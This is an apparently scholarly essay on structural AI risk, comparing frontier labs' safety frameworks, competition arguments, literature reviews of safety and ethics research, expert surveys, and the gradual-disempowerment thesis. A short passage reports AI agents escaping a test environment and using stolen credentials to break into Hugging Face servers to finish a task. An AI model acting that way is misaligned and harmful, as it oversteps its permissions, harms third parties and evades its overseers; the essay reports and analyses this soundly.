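| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI research and misalignment, in one combined area |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for existing and novel ones | Sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |

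OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds, and in *Path to Astra* it rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

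None of the three frameworks sets a threshold for market power or lost jobs. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest, because the company worries that very fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power, but it measures this only through AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. For example, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 81.

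The form of these documents partly explains the gap. A company can test whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon, but it can't test a model for monopoly, which depends on the company's rivals, customers and contracts. In Hilgartner's terms, the companies have made the model the object that poses the risk and its capabilities the cause of harm, so a structural risk has to be described as a property of a model before it can fit such a framework.

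The companies discuss some of the missing subjects elsewhere. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) covers workforce and economic transition under "AI resilience", separately from safety. Anthropic refers to its societal impacts research for concerns beyond catastrophic risk. Neither arrangement sets a level of harm at which the company must act, as a capability threshold does for hacking.

### Competition as a reason to promise less

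Competitive pressure appears in the frameworks mainly to explain why a company won't promise more. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with one set of plans for itself and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It calls this a "collective action problem" because, if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet.

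OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk".

Structural analysts would recognise this argument, and it may be correct, but it can make every developer's contribution look small. Suppose three companies sell models that could help terrorists make a weapon, and the chance of an attack is 10 percent as long as at least one of the models is available. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 10 percent, so each company can truthfully report that it adds nothing, even though the chance would fall to zero if all three withdrew their models. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis and defines it by reference to "the risks unavoidably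 posed by other AI systems". A constructivist would object to the word "unavoidably", since each of the other companies can say the same about its competitors' models.

Anthropic limits its use of the argument. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its rivals, when speed would gain it little. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost its lead.

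Observers disagreed about the February change. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre Dafoe used to direct, says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on in making important decisions. Both can be right, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise that a company may withdraw under competition.

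### Division of labour or boundary work

The DeepMind plan can be read as a sensible division of labour. Engineers know how to test and train models, while economists, governance researchers and legislators know more about markets and treaties. Shah and colleagues call their work half of the picture and ask for common standards. Critics of corporate power should welcome some of this restraint. If Google had published a plan for reorganising work and democracy, STS scholars would reasonably have asked who gave it the authority.

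STS also offers a less generous reading. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists mark off science from other activities to gain authority, keep out competitors or protect their independence. His best-known example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on evidence when he argued against religious authorities, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he argued against engineers. Both descriptions were partly true. Gieryn also observed that scientists can use such boundaries to avoid responsibility for the consequences of their work.

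On this reading, the company can sincerely acknowledge a problem by calling it structural while placing it outside its own duties. The frameworks offer some support for this, because the company treats competition as too political for it to solve but still as a good enough reason to relax its commitments. Shah and colleagues also take a political position when they write that premature regulation can often backfire and that airline deregulation, for example, brought economic benefits without a loss of safety. They may be right, but someone who wants stricter rules for AI would not consider this a technical point.

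Every division of labour leaves some work out of a given plan, so it isn't enough to show that this plan sets structural risks aside. The test is whether somebody is working on those risks and can affect what the company does.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

Staff and budgets would be a good first check, since a company that divides the work should have people studying competition, labour and concentrated power, with enough money to do it well. Headcount alone could mislead, because a large policy department may spend its time lobbying against regulation. It would be more useful to know whether the researchers can delay a product, as capability test results can. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. A comparable figure for structural work would be more informative than a paragraph about its importance.

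Some evidence supports the division of labour. Google DeepMind employs Dafoe. Shah and colleagues cite the company's own research on the ethics of AI assistants for some of their examples. A harder test is whether the company's researchers publish work that would cost it money if people acted on it, such as an analysis of Google's market power in AI.

The DeepMind plan's commitments look more like boundary work. For misuse, Shah and colleagues say that the company puts its strategy into practice through the Frontier Safety Framework. They name no team, document or deadline for structural risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, credits the 2026 version with several improvements but finds its new governance section thin. It says that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

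OpenAI went somewhat further in October 2026, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "pacing the frontier" through collective action among companies and government measures that change incentives. This remedy is structural, and it at least identifies who should act. But OpenAI promised that the concrete proposals would come later. How OpenAI acts when a government tries to adopt such measures, especially ones that would slow OpenAI itself, would be better evidence than the proposal.

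### Three dismissals at OpenAI

To meet the objection about the analyst's role, structural researchers inside a company also have to study their own employer. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what can happen when employees work with outsiders on the company's safety problems.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed to finish a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

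OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

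The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They feared the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

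Both accounts fit the public facts, because a company would probably cite confidentiality whether it was punishing critics or dismissing employees who had mishandled secrets. To choose between them, an outsider would need to see the rules and the messages, and to know whether OpenAI treats people who share similar material for commercial reasons the same way. Even if the researchers were right, three dismissals at one company would not show how AI companies usually treat internal critics, because the public rarely hears about researchers who raise a concern and keep their jobs.

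Neither side disputes that OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive information and also employs the people who may need to share that information with outsiders to show that something is wrong. Researchers at other AI companies work under similar conditions. A structural analyst would call this arrangement a conflict of interest in another industry.

Companies can reduce that conflict. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its safety policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company from carrying out the outside reviews that its policy requires. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers make it harder for any employee, including the chief executive, to get around their rules on using the models. These measures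 address the risk that a company's own people could cause harm, which the four areas in the DeepMind plan don't do explicitly, but Anthropic wrote the rules and can change them.

On 16 November, five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. If the assessors don't need OpenAI's approval to publish what employees tell them, they could provide better evidence about the company's culture than the dismissals do.

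## What AI safety researchers study and what their critics read

Defenders of the structural view say that critics keep attacking a narrowly technical idea of AI risk that safety researchers gave up years ago. Whether that is fair depends partly on which safety researchers the critics have read, because one company's plan can't show what a whole field thinks.

### Eighty-one papers from two databases

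The most systematic critical reading comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large academic databases, for works that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mention uncontrollable or rogue AI. The search found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, 78 items after reading the abstracts and 29 more during the full reading, which left 81.

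Bareis and colleagues then asked which material, institutional and economic conditions each paper discussed when explaining how an uncontrollable AI could arise. Almost none discussed any. Most treated AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues call this a technological determinist worldview and name three exceptions. Singler studied the stories people tell about an AI apocalypse. Thorstad pointed to limits on chips and research productivity. Leggett compared uncontrollable AI with a corporate market that already pursues a single goal, a return on capital, and explicitly addressed the power of the big technology companies.

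These papers don't represent AI safety as a whole, because such a search normally misses the places where much of the structural work appeared. If they did, the structural reply would fail. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their 2019 essay in Lawfare, an online policy outlet. Whittlestone and a co-author posted their clarification on a forum, and the DeepMind plan came out as a preprint, a paper posted online before any peer review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities.

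The search terms narrow the sample further because they select papers about extinction and rogue machines. An article on competition between AI companies would appear in the results only if it used that vocabulary, and the reviewers would have kept it only if existential risk was its main subject. The search also predates most of the recent papers on the AI race.

Some authors in the sample have written quite differently elsewhere. The sample includes Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Dung has since co-written two of the structural papers on the AI race. It also includes a paper Whittlestone co-wrote on early warning signs for the democratic governance of AI. Bareis and colleagues cite that paper as one of several that refer to a survey on when human-level AI will arrive.

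They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be the most rigorous, and they acknowledge that the two databases don't cover every publication or, apparently, every scientific view. Their result is still awkward for defenders of the structural view, because dozens of peer-reviewed papers predict catastrophe without discussing who would build, own or pay for the system that causes it. An STS scholar who starts with the academic literature, as scholars usually do, will find these papers first.

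### One manifesto for a whole camp

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, read much less text, but more closely. They use Jasanoff's idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of the future that influence what governments and funders do. They chose one manifesto-like text to represent each of three camps: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for everyone who warns of existential risk; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for those who want AI to develop faster; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critical scholars.

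The critics call MIRI's account fatalistic because it presents catastrophe as almost certain unless governments act together very soon. Yet by their own summary, MIRI blames a competitive arms race driven by powerful incentives and wants governments to create an international "off switch" for AI development. So even the text the critics picked considers more than the technology itself. MIRI's governance researchers went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem and report that Elon Musk has said he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

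Oldenburg and Papyshev's charge of determinism is also hard to use against safety researchers in particular, because they bring it against all three camps. For example, they find determinism in DAIR's view that AI will deepen existing inequalities unless communities resist. But if saying "this will happen unless people act" counts as determinism, then a flood warning is deterministic too. A stricter test is whether the author treats the cause itself, here competition, as something people made and could undo. MIRI does fairly well on that test, since it wants governments to stop the race.

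A close reading of this kind can show how a prominent text makes its case, but not how many safety researchers agree with it. Manifestos also tend to be more sweeping than ordinary research. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their analysis as a snapshot.

### Studying the community itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy took a third approach. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they studied how people become AI safety researchers and what the community rewards. They looked at four areas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

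Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching governments. Ahmed and colleagues also trace some of the funding to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who committed large sums to these causes in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his company went bankrupt.

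The study by Ahmed and colleagues covers the analyst's own role more fully than the other two critical studies do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on it to describe the danger of a monoculture in a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Ahmed and colleagues were also more likely than Bareis and colleagues to encounter structural arguments, because they studied the forums where people like Krueger and Whittlestone post. But because they studied how a community recruits and rewards people, they could show how its ideas spread, not how many members hold each idea.

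Other scholars have nevertheless used the work of Ahmed and colleagues to define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) both quote its sentence that safety practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. Both papers treat a general remark about one community as a description of everyone who works on AI safety.

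### Two fields at the same conferences

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of matches, so three safety keywords and one ethics keyword give 0.75. They found 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and only 609 mixed papers (any score in between).

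Next they mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one side. However, they count slightly more than half of these authors as mixed, meaning that the author has touched both subjects, if only through one keyword from the other side.

Roytburg and Miller also asked who connects the two fields. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels but kept the network unchanged.

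| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chains through the top 1 percent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains through the top 5 percent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

More than half of the chains pass through about 46 people, the top 1 percent. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the shuffled network depends on its busiest authors almost as much. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people. The last row is better evidence of separation, because safety and ethics researchers are harder to reach from each other than chance would predict.

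Ethics researchers and STS scholars are different groups, though Roytburg and Miller count STS among the sources of AI ethics. Technical safety researchers therefore rarely write papers with the colleagues most likely to raise constructivist objections, but they may still read those colleagues' work. The conferences leave out journals, preprints and company reports, so the study provides little evidence about governance researchers.

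### What the papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 safety papers. According to Fearnley and Habli, they complained that attention to existential risk had perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems. This usefully corrects critics who think the whole field writes about rogue superintelligence, but it doesn't help the structural reply, because work such as making a vision system more reliable is among the most technical safety research.

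Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later added 1,397 papers to the collection for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). These came from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and also GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where governance researchers work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories.

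Safety papers most often dealt with poor design choices, such as unsuitable models or benchmarks. The most common remedy was to make systems robust against attacks and unfamiliar inputs. Some papers did consider social causes. Systemic risks that build up gradually were among the most frequent specific concerns about lack of monitoring, and a few papers discussed AI-assisted coups and political destabilisation. Researchers in both fields worried about weak international coordination, but ethics researchers mostly wanted governance to establish liability, while safety researchers more often wanted it to keep systems technically reliable. Ethics researchers frequently used participatory methods, in which affected people help to design or judge a system, but safety researchers almost never did.

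The categories make safety research look somewhat more technical than it is. The ethics list has one heading for governance and another for social and economic studies, while the safety list has eight headings and covers governance mainly under "safe deployment engineering". A proposal for a treaty between the United States and China wouldn't fit naturally under any of the eight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also pool company papers with those of universities and nonprofits, so readers can't tell from the totals what the companies' own safety teams study.

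Definitions matter even more in the largest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central.

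But Silva and Oduro had told the models to put each paper in a single class. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and ethics meant research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or the unjust distribution of burdens. A paper about who bears the burdens of AI would usually have been classed as ethics, which explains at least part of the gap. They acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision. They also found that 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, a result that depends less on the definitions. Such metrics can measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but they reveal very little about why a company released the model.

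### A wider word is not a longer chain of causes

Defenders could reply that "safety" now means much more than it did, and Fearnley and Habli agree. They start from safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. In AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as a decline in emotional wellbeing. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute counted a system's influence on democracy among its safety-relevant properties. After the international AI summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun".

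Fearnley and Habli cite one text, published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that lists structural harms alongside accidents and misuse. Most of their other examples widen the range of harms but not the range of causes. A researcher can study biased hiring software only as a fault in its training data, while another can trace a physical harm, such as Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, to a governor's wish to attract technology companies. The structural reply needs safety researchers to do more of this tracing of harms to political and economic causes, and a longer list of harms doesn't prove that they do.

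Harding and Kirk-Giannini looked at how researchers decide what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many researchers would probably accept this, but in practice they often use one of two narrower definitions. Some limit the field to catastrophes caused by future systems, which makes privacy, bias and the concentration of private power marginal concerns. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out proposals such as licensing the most powerful models. The evidence comes mainly from mission statements, introductions for newcomers and influential papers, so it shows how some prominent people define the field but not how common each definition is.

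Harding and Kirk-Giannini want everyone to adopt the simple definition, but they accept that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. They also observe that safety researchers assume an outcome is harmful and measurable. Winner's objection to "risk" starts from that assumption. A vote by Tempe residents on whether to allow test cars might have been worth holding even if it prevented no crashes, but it would not count as AI safety under the widest definition proposed.

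Kirk-Giannini is also in the sample that Bareis and colleagues read. They list a paper he co-wrote among the speculative calculations of existential risk. Like Dung and Whittlestone, he has broader interests than any one of his papers covers.

### What researchers believe

The structural reply does not distinguish between what safety researchers believe, what they work on and what funders pay for. A researcher who studies how neural networks work internally may think competition between companies is the greater danger, but continue because that is the work they know how to do. A funder may agree and still pay for the neural network research because its results are easier to judge. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 80 see competition as a major cause of risk, 10 study it and 2 have a grant to do so. A defender would cite the 80 and a critic the 10, both correctly.

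The newest survey that bears on belief is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5 over the years 2025 to 2030. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, with and without "pragmatic" new safety measures. These are the four risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with new measures |
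| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The scores are too close to rank the four, but two of them are social processes rather than properties of a machine. The experts also thought that fairly modest measures could more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition, which suggests they didn't see the race as inevitable. They were less hopeful about concentrated power. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse. The survey didn't specify the measures, so different experts may have imagined very different policies.

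The severity ratings also have a selection effect, because each expert rated only risks within their own expertise. The people who judged how bad competition is were therefore those who study it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent chose power centralization, the second most common answer. Competition was not among the five most common.

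These were AI experts of many kinds, not just safety researchers. The difference matters because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core safety concepts, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried about catastrophe. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) surveyed safety and governance researchers, and one of their scenarios was a war made worse by AI. But they ran the survey in August 2020, before ChatGPT and the present race. The best current evidence suggests that experts in general worry about structural causes, but it does not show how many technical safety researchers share that worry.

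### What gets funded

Funding is the least studied of the three. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave it out, although they suspect it helps keep the two fields apart. Ahmed and colleagues show that one donor could strengthen a whole community within a year, but they don't break down the field's funding by research topic.

Silva and Oduro suggest that companies' safety frameworks could steer funding towards technical work, because the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and those tests affect which projects can win funding and publication. This is plausible, since a company that has promised to measure hacking ability has a reason to pay for better hacking tests. Few frameworks give companies a similar reason to pay for research on discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions: the chipmaker Nvidia, whose framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the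 AI company Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. But they assert the link between frameworks and funding without measuring it. Measuring it would require sorting grants and company research budgets by topic, and companies rarely publish those budgets.

Critics and survey researchers also have funders. A German federal ministry paid for the work of Bareis and colleagues. Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the survey of 272 experts and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results. They disclose the bank's role, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe disclosed OpenAI's support. The question of how funding affects what researchers choose to study applies to all of this work.

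### Governance researchers and technical researchers

The structural reply is right about the causes that governance researchers consider. Few of them still look only at faulty machines and malicious users, so the criticism that they do is outdated. Even general introductions to the subject now discuss structural causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes how one company's decision to cut safety testing puts pressure on the others, and attributes the lack of time for safety work to investors' quarterly demands.

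However, it classifies these pressures as "risk amplifiers". It treats competition as something that makes other dangers worse, so the analysis still starts from a list of dangers that somebody else has chosen. Governance researchers have added links to the causal chain, but the chain still usually ends in a catastrophe. The evidence that answers constructivist critiques about causes does not answer those about the framing.

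Critics have a stronger case against technical researchers, at least about their work. Most of the papers study models and measure results automatically. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which asked researchers in safety, ethics and neighbouring fields about methods such as interviews and surveys, found that technical researchers were more likely to undervalue these methods and collaborated less often across disciplines. This goes beyond a division of labour, because it concerns how technical researchers regard research on people. But it doesn't prove that they think better engineering would be enough. The DeepMind researchers, for example, left structural risks out of their plan but called governance at least as important as their own research.

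One sign that the fields are converging is that the wording of safety papers' titles and abstracts has become more like that of the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found this by comparing the wording year by year, caution that AI writing tools may simply be making all scientific papers sound alike.

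## Gradual disempowerment, the fullest structural account

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments through many small, reasonable decisions to use AI instead of a person, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. This loss might have no clear date, unlike the disasters in most accounts of AI risk, including structural ones, which end in an event such as a war or the escape of a dangerous system. David Krueger, who objected to the term "accident risk" because it absolves developers, is one of the six authors.

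The theory of gradual disempowerment is a hard test of how the structural view handles framing and responsibility, because it treats "humanity" as the thing at risk and describes a harm that can occur without anyone doing anything wrong.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and ask why. One reason is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that all these systems run on human work and thought, so they function less well if they neglect people too badly. This second reason is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society where it didn't hold.

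Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so production roughly follows human needs. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Cultures need people to pass ideas on, and an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out.

These ties weaken as people hand the work to AI. People who no longer earn wages have little influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, and it can police them with machines instead of people who might refuse orders. If AI systems produce most news, songs and conversation, ideas that do people no good can flourish. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, AI may be better than people at earning the reward.

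Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice this and still fail to stop it, because trouble in one system makes the others harder to repair. For instance, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that have grown rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and the resulting laws make them richer still. Competition also puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, much as in Dafoe's theory. People might eventually lack the resources even to feed themselves, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call the risk existential.

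The historical part of this argument needs a qualification, because dependence on human work protects people mainly when they can withhold it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people and did not serve their interests. People usually had to win the power to withhold their work through unions, votes, laws and sometimes war. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even the cruellest owner needed his workers alive, and that full automation would remove even that protection. But much of the protection they fear losing was a political achievement, and some people never had much of it.

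"Gradual Disempowerment" first proposes measurement, such as tracking AI's share of economic activity. To limit AI's influence, it suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people. To strengthen human influence, it suggests faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. It also calls for research on keeping a whole civilisation, not just one AI system, aligned with human interests. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

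### From many users to a process without a driver

Krueger had already written about the problem with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) urged researchers to study what happens when many people delegate tasks to many AI systems. Systems that each obey their own user can still do damage together. Critch and Krueger listed economic displacement and "human enfeeblement" among hazardous social conditions, which mattered mainly because they could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system that nobody could stop. Kulveit and colleagues instead treat displacement itself as a possible catastrophe.

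Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, described how such a process could continue without anyone directing it. In one of his stories, companies automate their management, outcompete the rest and trade more and more with each other. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and it gradually uses up resources that people need to live. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean one, such as a war or an economy, that depends little on which agents carry out which parts. If one company leaves a profitable market, another takes its place, so the process passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test almost by definition.

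Explanations like this refer to roles, such as producer or regulator, instead of particular firms. They can still be political, because an analyst can ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, or whether an industry controls its own regulator. But Critch introduces his stories as ones in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". That framing leads easily to the DeepMind plan's category of harms for which no single agent is at fault.

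In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario for accumulative risk is set in 2040, after fakes have ruined public debate, governments have extended surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments facing their own crises can't organise a common response. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence itself a catastrophe, so their theory doesn't depend on a final shock.

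Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) is closer to a general theory of structural risk. Kilian separates existing social causes from causes in the AI systems, and adds harmful feedback loops between society and technology. His definition of structural risk includes power asymmetries.

### Whose influence declines

Kulveit and colleagues presented a shorter version at a 2025 machine learning conference under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A claim about humanity as a whole can hide what happens to different groups of people. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, raised this problem in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people might stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own the machines, and that all the income would go to these owners unless AI systems earned wages of their own.

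In a hypothetical society of 100 people, for example, everyone earns the same wage at first, but ten people own all the capital. AI then multiplies total income by ten and eliminates wages.

| Situation | Total income | Each of the 10 owners | Each of the other 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI: 60 in wages, 40 in profits | 100 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| After AI, without a tax | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| After AI, with a 10 percent tax shared equally | 1,000 | 91 | 1 |

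Humans receive all the income in every case, so "humanity" loses nothing. But without a tax, nine in ten people have no income. With the tax, they are better off than before AI but depend on a government that no longer needs their work.

Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands. He doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all gradually lose power if they had truthful AI advisers and only a few rivals to negotiate with. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the chance that everyone still loses power is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. An early commenter on the forum post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* also thought concentration was more likely. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay that builds on the theory, allows that a few actors may gain at everyone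 else's expense, or that all of them may end up in a situation nobody wanted.

Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes only work if the state enforces them, so people without wages would need the state more than ever. He also distinguished formal power from real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation is often more like its servant. He added that money does not guarantee cultural influence, since anonymous accounts run by people with almost no economic power can affect what Elon Musk thinks.

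Another reader pointed out that British kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and its supporters later drove out James II. This makes the example less useful for a theory of gradual drift but more useful to constructivists, because the kings' power went to other people. Someone who studied only the kings would have seen them lose influence but missed the rise of Parliament.

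One of Kulveit's co-authors gave the modern example that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Davidson thought this again favoured concentration, this time among people legally allowed to invest. Anthropic has since gone public, in November 2026 (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). Anyone with savings and a brokerage account now has a better chance of sharing in its profits, but people without savings do not. Company owners and legislators determined who could invest, and they could have chosen differently.

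Later work acknowledges the problem without solving it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, and concedes that this number doesn't specify how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest. Two societies could therefore have the same number even if most people had some say in one and a small elite ran the other.

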